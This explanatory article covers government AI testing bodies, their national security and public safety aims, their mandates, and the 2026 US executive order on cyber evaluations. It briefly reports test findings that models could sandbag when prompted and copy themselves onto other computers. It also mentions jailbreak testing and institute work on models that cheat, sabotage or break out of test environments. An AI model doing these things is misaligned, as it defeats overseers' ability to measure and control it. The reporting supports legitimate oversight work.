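# National security and public safety aims in government AI evaluation

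## National security, public safety and the bodies that test AI

Government bodies test advanced AI models to find out what dangerous things the models can do, whether their safeguards hold, and how they behave without instructions on how to act. They mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Governments began setting up dedicated institutes for this testing after November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted an international summit on AI safety and the British and American governments each announced one. The European Union, China, Japan and Singapore also have bodies that test AI models or require tests of them.

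Governments test AI for two reasons. The national security aim is to protect the state and its military, intelligence or strategic position against adversaries. The public safety aim is to protect people from serious harm, whether it comes from crime, accidents, faulty products or the system's own behaviour. Officials often give both reasons together. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the fields the institute tests as "critical to national security and public safety". That is accurate for many tests, since one measurement can serve both aims, but for others someone has to choose between the two.

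### Telling the two aims apart

English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection from harm in general and "security" for protection from intentional harm, as the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, noted in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). For example, preventing cracks in aircraft wings is a matter of aviation safety, while stopping passengers from carrying knives is a matter of airport security. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both, including in writing about AI. The choice of "safety" or "security" in an English translation of a Chinese AI rule therefore reflects the translator's decision as much as the drafter's.

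The words "security" and "safety" do not match the two aims exactly. Fraud is a security matter in the everyday sense because the fraudster intends harm, and the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* puts fraud and child sexual abuse in the remit of the UK's institute, alongside chemical weapons and cyberattacks. But an ordinary fraudster does not threaten the British state. A test of how much a model helps with fraud serves the public safety aim because it protects people, whatever the institute is called. Four questions are a better guide to classifying a test than these words.

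| Question | National security aim | Public safety aim |
|---|---|---|
| Whom or what does the test protect? | The state and its military, intelligence or strategic position | People |
| Against whom or what? | Adversaries, above all hostile governments and those who work for them | Any cause of serious harm, including criminals, accidents, faulty products and the AI system itself |
| Who is the client for the finding? | Officials who defend the state or plan its operations | Whoever can reduce the harm: developers, regulators, hospitals, police, users |
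| What counts as success? | The state keeps or improves its position against adversaries | Fewer people come to serious harm |

The last row needs some explaining, because national security is partly a relative good: a state is secure or insecure compared with its rivals. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump made it policy to harden American computer systems against outside threats and also to "cultivate America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities". An official with that brief who learns that a new model is unusually good at breaking into networks has learned of a threat and of a weapon. An official concerned only with public safety has learned of a threat, and perhaps of a way to find flaws before criminals do. The two could part company over a newly found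 flaw in common software. Public safety wants it mended everywhere, at once, while an intelligence agency may have a use for it in an adversary's network. (Trump's order leans toward mending. He told the Treasury secretary to form a clearinghouse, with industry, that finds such flaws and coordinates the patches.)

A testing body's client affects what it can publish. Under the same order, US agencies measure models' cyber abilities through a classified process and share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". By contrast, US officials who test car safety run cars with dummies inside into walls and share the crash data with the public, a comparison made in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes trends for governments, industry and the public but withholds the details of its high-risk tasks.

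### A hospital, a chatbot and a foreign model

Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network and lock its patient records. This is a public safety matter because the harm falls on patients and the attacker wants money. It also concerns national security, because a hostile government could use the same model in the same way, and a country is weaker in a conflict if an intruder can shut down its hospitals. Trump's order addresses both concerns. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure, "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities", get better cyber defences, and it directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Testers need only measure how far the model can get into a network like the hospital's. The hospital's technical staff and a national cyber agency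 will want different details from that test, but both want the break-in to fail.

A chatbot can harm a user who is becoming ill without any adversary being involved. Suppose he writes that his neighbours are sending him messages through the television, and the chatbot agrees with him night after night, until he stops sleeping and stops seeing his doctor. The product's ordinary behaviour caused the harm, so a test for it would be useful to the developer, regulators and doctors, and would succeed if fewer users got worse. A defence ministry has no obvious use for such a test, but government testers can still study the subject. UK AI Security Institute staff reported that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and their methods include randomised trials that measure emotional dependence. The subject is more contentious in the United States, where,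 according to the Center for AI Policy, some people now count emotional harm as part of "AI safety" and the issue is highly partisan. The test would also serve national security if a hostile government had tuned the chatbot to unsettle serving soldiers, because intelligence officers would then want the result as much as the doctors.

A foreign model that repeats its government's claims, say about who owns a disputed island, could give that government influence over what citizens and officials believe, even though it injures nobody. In the United States, evaluating this risk is explicitly the job of a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the evaluation of "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems among the centre's tasks,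 along with backdoors and other covert behaviour. "Super Intelligence" is the present administration's term for all AI. The evaluations serve officials who must decide, for instance, whether to allow a model on government networks, and the aim is to prevent the foreign government from gaining influence through it.

This case is the least settled of the three, because the same slanted answer could come from a domestic model. Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, told Parliament that UK AISI would test models wherever they came from. But Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, also said that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, which other parts of the department handle. Taken together, the American and British positions make a slanted answer a question of security if it comes from an adversary's model and a question of bias if it comes from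 a domestic one. This distinction is defensible, since a hostile government's purpose is part of the danger, but it means that testers cannot classify such an answer from the text alone and have to know, or assume, something about who shaped the model and why.

### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it refuses to do, or how it behaves. Testers start with a concern, such as that a model could help a novice produce a virus, and break it into tasks they can mark. They usually run the model on each task more than once because its answers can vary; UK AI Security Institute testers normally make ten runs. A program, a human expert or another model then marks the results. Testers also need a baseline to interpret the scores. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the institute's biology questions, so a model that gets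 half of them right has done better than the experts.

A capability test measures the most a model can do, usually with its safeguards off. UK AISI has models answer sets of questions, write laboratory instructions and operate in a cyber range, a simulated computer network used to measure a model's ability to carry out an attack. It also measures uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. In one study, non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for viral recovery, the process of obtaining live virus. Those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A model may fail a capability test because the tester did not draw out its full ability. Models do better with scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and split a job into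 steps. On one public set of programming tasks in late 2024, the best scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a minimal set-up. The institute's staff acknowledge that they may therefore underestimate the most a model can do.

A safeguard test measures whether refusals and filters stop harmful use of the version of a model that the public gets. Specialists try to jailbreak the model, which means tricking it into giving an answer that its safeguards should block. UK AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, but for some kinds of malicious request, two models released six months apart differed fortyfold in how much expert work a jailbreak took. Measuring that effort is more useful than recording a pass or a fail, because a casual offender might give up on the harder model even though a determined specialist got through both.

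A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do unasked, such as deceiving, flattering or exceeding its instructions. It is easily confused with a capability test on the same subject. Between 2023 and 2025, models' success rate rose from 5% to 60% on UK AISI's self-replication tasks, which are simplified exercises in copying themselves onto other computers. The institute also found that models could sometimes sandbag, or do badly on purpose in a test, when prompted to. Both are capability results because the testers told the models what to do. Whether models do either of these things unprompted is a question about behaviour. The institute had no evidence that they did in the models it covered, which companies had released up to October 2025.

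None of these scores measures risk by itself. Even if a model can plan a break-in, carrying one out also requires a vulnerable target and either a person with a motive or a reason for the model to act without one. UK AISI's staff warn that their evaluations do not capture everything that determines real-world effects. National security and public safety officials may also make different assumptions about the missing factors, even when they start from the same score.

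### The main bodies

The bodies that test AI differ most in their legal powers. The European Commission founded its AI Office by a decision of January 2024, according to the OECD's entry *EU AI Office* (2026), and the office can compel developers to cooperate. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act gives it the power to evaluate general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to order corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

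American and British testers rely on developers' consent. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers. Executive Order 14409 gives a newer role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Its director decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those above a classified threshold of cyber capability. Developers still choose whether to submit a model, and the order creates no licensing power.

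| Body | Parent | Legal powers over developers | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None to compel a test; works by agreement | To give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI |
| CAISSI | US Department of Commerce, within NIST | None to compel a test; voluntary agreements | To be industry's main contact for testing, and to evaluate capabilities that may put national security at risk |
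| NSA | US Department of War | Director designates covered frontier models; developers give access voluntarily | Under the 2026 order, to assess advanced cyber capabilities |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Can demand information and model access, require corrective measures, and fine up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | To oversee the EU AI Act and supervise general-purpose models |
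| Cyberspace Administration of China | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission of the Communist Party | Can require a security assessment before a public chatbot launches | To promote generative AI while protecting national security and the public interest |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and Digital Agency | None; publishes methods and guides | To study and promote evaluation methods and standards for AI safety |
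| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | None; does research and testing | To advance the science of AI safety |

A body's name and parent organization don't reliably indicate which aim it serves. The Japan AI Safety Institute defines AI safety broadly enough to include fairness, privacy, transparency and security against outside attack. Its secretariat is in a technology promotion agency, but its slides list twelve participating ministries and agencies (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). A list from Japan's Cabinet Office includes the Defence Ministry, the police and the National Security Secretariat, as well as the ministries for health and agriculture. CAISI is part of a civilian commerce department but concentrates on risks to national security.

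The bodies' budgets also differ. CAISI receives $10 million a year, which ABC News put at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Cabinet Office described the Japanese institute's budget and staff as far smaller than those of the American or British institute. Several of these bodies also work together. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to form a network of safety institutes. The Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute* lists the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore and the European Union among the network's members, but not China.

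Some of these bodies have changed names, and older documents use the old ones. The British and American bodies both began as AI Safety Institutes. The British one was set up in November 2023, and the American one was announced that month and set up in February 2024. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and ministers and critics disagree over how far its work changed. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), under a plan set out in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as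 “Super Intelligence”* (2026). By 12 October the centre had its present name, CAISSI, which appears in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that some agencies were still writing "AI". Outside the US government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond any human one.

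## Choosing which risks to test

A testing body doesn't have enough staff to study every possible risk, so it has to rank them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains how it does this in *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025). It asks whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced models make it much worse, and whether a government-backed body is best placed to work on it. Using these criteria, it chose six fields: cyber misuse, "dual-use science" (research skills that could also help someone do harm), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, resilience of society, and AI's influence on people. Another body could weigh the same factors differently and choose other fields.

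### Five ways to rank a risk

Ranking risks by severity usually favours the national security aim, because the worst events that officials can imagine are attacks. But the ranking depends on whether they measure severity by the worst case or by expected deaths. Suppose an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year and would kill 20,000 people, while a faulty product kills 60 people every year, one at a time. The attack ranks first by worst case but second by expected deaths, with 20 a year against 60.

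Safety engineers have argued for decades about which risks to focus on. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces the argument to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr separated societal risk, now defined as the probability of an event with many deaths, from individual risk, the yearly probability that any one person dies. A body that looks only at societal risk will mostly choose national security subjects, and it cannot determine by measurement whether that choice is right.

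Choosing risks by likelihood favours public safety, since fraud and bad advice are everyday events and chemical attacks are rare. But nobody has good data on how often a danger created by a new model will occur. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI, which it could not do if it waited for accident statistics.

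A third criterion is whether a person intends the harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines *AI safety* as concerning unintended harm in settings without an adversary. A body that tested only for deliberate misuse would cover weapons, hacking and crime, but not accidents, biased decisions or users' dependence on chatbots. It would also have to exclude models that escape human control, which is why the UK does not apply the criterion strictly. In the statement renaming the institute, Kyle cited a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves".

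Choosing risks that require secret knowledge to test favours national security almost by definition. The 2023 paper argued that only governments could run national security evaluations, because they require very sensitive knowledge. A university can find out whether a model ranks job applicants unfairly, but it may have no lawful way to learn whether a model's advice on a weapon is correct.

Last, a body can leave a risk alone because another regulator covers it. The founding paper promised to avoid duplication and to concentrate on research that others could not or did not do. In practice this excludes public safety subjects, since equality, privacy and consumer protection already have regulators and laws. It is a good reason to drop a subject only if the other regulator actually runs the test, rather than just having a legal duty to deal with the harm.

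### The written mandates

The British mandate of February 2025 is mainly about security, but it also covers a good deal of public safety. It includes crimes against ordinary people as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and Kyle announced a criminal misuse team to work on those crimes with the Home Office, the interior ministry. He also named the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre as partners. The UK government's press release said that the institute "will not focus on" bias or free speech, but also quoted Kyle as saying that its work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament, less firmly, that the institute's work "doesn't centre on" bias or free speech.

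In its June 2025 statement, the US Department of Commerce told CAISI to focus its national security evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The department did not define "demonstrable". The word plausibly rules out scenarios that no current test can show, such as a model taking over its developer, but it does not rule out bias, which is quite easy to demonstrate. *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), from the UK technology department (DSIT), describes a British project in which researchers gave nine language models near-identical CVs under different names and had each model rank them 200 times per job. The rankings showed racial and gender bias, and the direction of the bias varied by job. One model tended to prefer women for a human resources post and men for a software engineering post. The department's list of examples therefore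 does more than the word "demonstrable" to keep CAISI's tests close to weapons and hacking.

The American mandate also includes duties with no British counterpart. The US Department of Commerce told CAISI to assess the capabilities of adversaries' AI, the adoption of foreign systems and "the state of international AI competition", and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. A finding that Chinese models are catching up, or that more firms are using them, matters to someone who sees security as a position relative to rivals, even if it involves no attack or injury. The current mandate, on NIST's page for the centre, keeps these duties.

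By March 2026 this part had grown. In a presentation that month, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five focus areas:

- supporting the spread of AI through the US economy
- shaping the international environment to support adoption of American AI
- tracking strategic competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Only the last two are security work in the ordinary sense. Protecting the public is not among them, although secure deployment would protect users as well as the state. The agencies on CAISI's taskforce for national security testing also lean towards national security. They are Homeland Security, Energy, the Department of War, the NSA and one health body, the National Institutes of Health.

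Some work on wider harms continues elsewhere in NIST, where the Information Technology Laboratory runs a programme that helps organisations assess the positive and negative effects of AI systems they deploy. But the same presentation lists an instruction from President Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's guide to handling AI risks, the risk management framework. In March 2026, NIST still listed the revised framework as future work.

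### The objections, and who tests for the dropped harms

British critics objected within days of the renaming. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the change risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, argued in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards* that security and transparency support each other. He said that if the government stopped looking at what data goes into models, it would leave those decisions to the largest internet platforms.

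The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, raised concerns that restoring bias to the mandate would not have addressed. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, welcomed the prospect of the British institute investigating the dangers of using frontier models in defence, but feared that it would do so superficially and give the models "a clean chit before they are ready". She also wanted the evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry.

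A government spokesperson replied through UKTN that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute". This is wrong about the original plan. Under the heading "Evaluation priorities", the UK government's founding paper lists four areas that early tests would "likely" cover, including societal impacts such as "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination". Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the institute, had promised that it would examine social harms "like bias and misinformation" along with the most extreme risks.

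The reply is more accurate about what the institute did. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 25 blog posts from February 2024 to the renaming, and none has a title about bias. They cover cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, agents, and safeguards. The institute had done little visible work to keep the promise that critics of the 2025 decision were defending.

The government also said that other parts of government handle bias. Kyle cited a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that AI systems work as they should. The challenge ended in March 2025, about a month after he cited it, having paid a little over £465,000 to four projects. According to DSIT, all four found some bias in the systems they examined. In one, which directly concerned physical safety, a King's College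 London team found that a model being piloted to predict cardiac arrest in hospital did worse for patients with short medical records, including younger patients and emergency admissions.

The technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) still cited the finished competition in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from November, alongside existing equality, data protection and sector rules, and gave much the same answer in December. The assurance work has more money. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes an £11 million scheme to develop new assurance methods. The scheme may produce better tests, but it does not itself oblige anyone to run them on a frontier model.

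The remaining bodies are the regulators, three of which gave evidence to Parliament in February 2026. The transcript, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), outlines their powers. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, but its powers apply only to particular uses of AI in the sectors it oversees, and its witness said that online safety law did not clearly cover some chatbots and image generators. The Information Commissioner's Office can act wherever an AI system processes personal data, and was about to gain powers to demand technical reports. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's remit is the closest to the dropped subject, but it has the least money for the work. Its budget had been £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair called a 35% cut over ten years. None of the three can refuse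 approval to an AI product before launch.

Other parts of the British government deal with biased AI, mostly by enforcing the law on systems already in use. In its replies, the government does not name anyone who tests frontier models for bias before release, as UK AISI tests them for cyber skills. Whether that gap matters depends on where bias causes harm. A hospital or recruitment system needs testing where people use it, which a sector regulator is better placed to ensure. But a fault in a general-purpose model could spread to many such systems at once, so an early central test would save a lot of repeated work.

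### Does a security framing lower the bar?

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue more broadly against the security framing. They start from the engineering view that nobody can call a system safe without a threshold, a level of risk above which someone must act. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level people already accept in daily life. On this view, engineers in a democracy measure the risk, and the public and its representatives decide how much to tolerate.

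No legislature or international body has settled risk thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have set their own instead, and have used a supposed arms race with China to justify loose ones. They see a shift away from the mixture of societal and individual risk that Starr associated with democracies, and toward the societal scale that he associated with military organisations and autocracies.

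A traditional safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. It can include numerical limits on failure. At the weakest of four standard integrity levels, a safety function may fail 1–10% of the times it is needed, and at the strictest, 0.001–0.01%. General capability tests don't provide such figures for a targeting system or a power station. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. If a national security framing leads officials to accept general tests in place of specific ones, it could damage national security, because armed forces may adopt models that are unreliable and open to attack. Civilians would be exposed too, since military safety standards often set precedents for civilian ones.

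The argument is strongest where a test result helps someone decide whether to buy or deploy a model. According to a NIST notice, CAISI has an agreement to support evaluation when federal agencies procure AI, so there is a real risk that a buyer will read a general score as a certificate. The argument is weaker against tests for dangerous abilities. The UK government wrote in 2023 that the institute would not designate any system as "safe", and a finding that a model can break into networks is useful even if no one claims the model is fit for a job.

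Khlaaf and Myers West also name Britain's AI Security Institute among the bodies that replaced safety engineering with capability tests. This is only partly fair, because the institute's agenda describes using fault tree analysis, a standard method in nuclear and aviation safety, to map how people could lose control of a model. However, the agenda does not give a tolerable probability of that happening. Because AI never had agreed risk thresholds, Khlaaf and Myers West cannot show that the security framing lowered them. Their evidence is that AI falls short of what nuclear and defence engineers demand, and that officials and companies invoke competition with China when they argue for speed.

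Defenders of a narrow mandate reply that it protects the testing body from closure. A new government has little reason to close a centre that studies weapons and hacking, whereas work on bias or misinformation invites accusations of censorship. When Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, reorganised the American institute, he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, but he kept the testing. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a notice from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the result as the same core mission under a new name, with bipartisan support. Two Republicans and two Democrats later sponsored a US Senate bill, *To establish artificial intelligence standards, metrics, and evaluation tools* (2026).

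British experience supports the reply less well. A narrow mandate may have saved the American centre, but the British institute does not seem to have needed one to survive. It kept its broad mandate when Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024, and the narrowing came seven months later. It has since survived another change of prime minister. In September 2026, under Andy Burnham, Jade Leung became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), and the government website now lists the institute as part of the Cabinet Office. The language around it has moved back toward public safety. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) spoke of protecting people from "new social harms" and called the safety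 of the British public his "non-negotiable priority".

### What the institutes published in 2026

Each body's published work can be compared with its mandate. The AI Security Institute blog lists 41 posts from 2 February to 26 October 2026. NIST's list of CAISI notices is undated, but about 13 appear to be from 2026, judging by their order and contents. The table assigns each item one subject, judged from its title and summary.

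| Main subject | UK AISI posts | CAISSI notices |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of Chinese models | 2 (5%) | 4 (31%) |
| Other cyber capability and defence | 7 (17%) | 0 |
| Models acting against instructions, and how to oversee them | 11 (27%) | 0 |
| Biology, crime and jailbreaks | 4 (10%) | 0 |
| Effects on users, work and society | 4 (10%) | 0 |
| Test methods, guidance and standards | 9 (22%) | 7 (54%) |
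| Partnerships | 4 (10%) | 2 (15%) |
| Total | 41 | 13 |

The British institute's largest subject, with eleven posts, is models that cheat, sabotage, break out of test environments or otherwise do what nobody asked, and ways of monitoring them. Two of these posts concern a single incident in the institute's own testing, so the total partly reflects an eventful autumn. Without those two, the total would still match the nine posts on cyber subjects, which include two on Chinese models. Harm from a system's own behaviour needs no human adversary and belongs to the public safety aim, so this is a lot of work on it for an institute with "Security" in its name.

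The four British posts on users and society cover flattery by chatbots, whether AI systems admit to being AI, what people use agents for, and productivity at work. None of the 41 titles mentions bias, which fits the mandate. But the mandate did not end social research altogether, and the institute also published a study in September 2025 of whether chatbots misinform voters.

The American list closely matches the March 2026 focus areas. Four of the thirteen notices assess particular models, all of them Chinese: two from Z.ai, one from DeepSeek, and Kimi K3, which CAISI assessed jointly with the British institute. The other nine cover methods, guidance, standards and partnerships.

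Counts like these are a rough guide to effort. One post may report a year of experiments while another announces a new partnership, and with only 13 American notices, moving one to another category changes a share by eight percentage points. Secrecy also distorts both columns. The British institute leaves its work on dual-use science out of its published research agenda, so two posts on biology probably understate that work. According to NIST, CAISI's agreements with American developers give it access to models before and after release and provide for confidential sharing of the results. Tests of American models under those agreements may never produce a notice, so the 31% probably overstates how much of the centre's testing is about China.

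## Deciding which agency tests and how it gets the models

Once a government has chosen which risks to test for, it can assign the tests to a civilian science body such as CAISI or UK AISI, an intelligence agency such as the NSA, or a regulator such as the EU AI Office. In the United States and Britain, this choice also affects how many models the agency can test, because developers provide them voluntarily and may refuse an agency they distrust.

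### Three homes for testing

The table compares the usual strengths and weaknesses of each home. Individual agencies vary.

| | Civilian science body | Intelligence agency | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Measurement and machine learning; borrows knowledge of weapons and hacking | Hacking, codebreaking and foreign threats; little on health or consumer harm | The industry it oversees; often short of AI specialists |
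| Clearance | Partial; relies on partners for secret knowledge and secure sites | Full | Usually little |
| Trust | Developers and foreign scientists cooperate fairly readily | Developers and foreign governments may hold back; the public cannot check its work | The public can read its rules; developers may disclose only what the law demands |
| Independence | Needs ministers for its budget and developers for its access | Does not need developers' goodwill to survive, but serves the security services' priorities | Often has legal protection and can compel access |
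| Conflict of interest | May go easy on developers to keep its access | May want to use the abilities it measures | May be slow to admit that a product it passed is dangerous |

An intelligence agency is well suited to national security testing when testers need classified information to judge a model's answers and when the results are for another security agency. It is less suited to public safety testing, because hospitals, product regulators and ordinary users can rarely read its findings.

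A regulator can use test results to set rules, as the US car safety regulator does when it bases national standards on its crash tests, according to ABC News. No American agency can do the same for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer regulator, does have a say in AI policy. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that its chairman would lead a White House task force with the director of national intelligence. That role doesn't give the commission any models to test.

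Some bodies fit more than one category. The US Department of Energy's national laboratories are science bodies, but three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, also design nuclear weapons and have classified facilities. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government, describes them as possible sites for secret evaluations. They would be a natural choice if biology or chemistry became the main worry, but in 2026 the main worry was hacking.

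### The dispute over who should lead

The dispute over which US agency should test AI models peaked in May 2026. One person quoted in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, The Washington Post) called it a "knife fight". Anthropic had built Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in software, and had withheld it from general release. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a small White House office led by Sean Cairncross, proposed a large evaluation centre within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US spy agencies. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, Commerce Department officials objected that companies would be less willing to volunteer their models and that safety testing would become the job of the security services.

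Both sides had a reasonable case. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, said that putting an intelligence agency in charge of testing made a lot of sense given those agencies' deep knowledge of cybersecurity, but that CAISI had a head start in testing models. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the NSA the most capable hacking tools. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reported that he also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. His argument supports giving the NSA early access to models, but it doesn't show that the NSA should be the one to judge them, since two agencies can test the same model.

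OpenAI and other companies argued that a civilian agency should do the testing. Their preference is good evidence for the Commerce Department's point about cooperation, because the government needs these companies' consent. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the agency's tests, since a company might also prefer the tester with the least power over it.

Trump's order in June gave the central decision to the NSA and did not create the centre that Cairncross's office had proposed. NIST, CAISI's parent, received only a right to be consulted. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The rivalry continued after the order. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that by mid-June Cairncross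 thought the Treasury, under Scott Bessent, had become too involved.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3, which deals with testing, gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. **Benchmark.** The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. They consult several White House offices and NIST.
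2. **Threshold.** Officials fix the level of capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. **Decision.** The NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War.
4. **Access.** A developer may ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", the organisations that use it ahead of general release.
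5. **No licence.** Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

The order is somewhat unclear about the NSA director's power. The Federal Register text directs officials to "determine the threshold" and then assigns "such a determination" to the director. Read literally, this lets the director choose the threshold, but it could mean only that the director decides which models exceed a threshold chosen jointly. Under either reading, NIST has no formal say at this stage, because the order lists it among the bodies to consult on the process but omits it from the list for the determination.

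The NSA's influence is probably greater than its formal share of the work, because it is the partner best able to build a difficult cyber test. The Treasury had done little on AI policy before Mythos. CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, according to Horizon.

The 30 days are a maximum, and they run before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned that a review could be too short to find the risks, that major developers could decline to take part, and that officials could define covered models too narrowly. It also noted that the order provided no new funding.

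The benchmark measures only cyber capability. The order's wording would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone grow a virus, or a chatbot that harmed ill or lonely users. The process can still serve public safety, because criminals also break into networks, but it informs the NSA's director about only one of the risks the public faces.

### The framework finalised in August

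The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not say what the framework contained. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order required secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework. An official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026) that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

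The next day, White House staff showed the document to invited companies. People briefed on the meetings described it in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition.
- It excludes open-weight models and disclaims any restriction on them once their makers have released them.
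- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with limits on staff access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This makes the test more informative about what users will get, but it leaves less time to fix a problem before the planned release.

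Excluding open-weight models is hard to justify by risk alone. Testing before release matters more for these models because nobody can recall them if a danger emerges later, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model. The exclusion makes more sense as a policy to avoid burdening American open-weight developers.

Companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but they could not scan or photograph the text, and a month later some were working from memory. One source told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling industry "you know what I mean" (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). Sources also said it was still unclear who would review the models. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner,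 2026) said that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the framework covered or who had access to the document.

Officials have good reason to hide the test questions, because a developer could train a model to score low on them, but less reason to hide the rule for which developers must submit models. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the benchmark classified while publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether to expect a review. Companies would probably still complain about where the threshold was set.

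### How voluntary the access is

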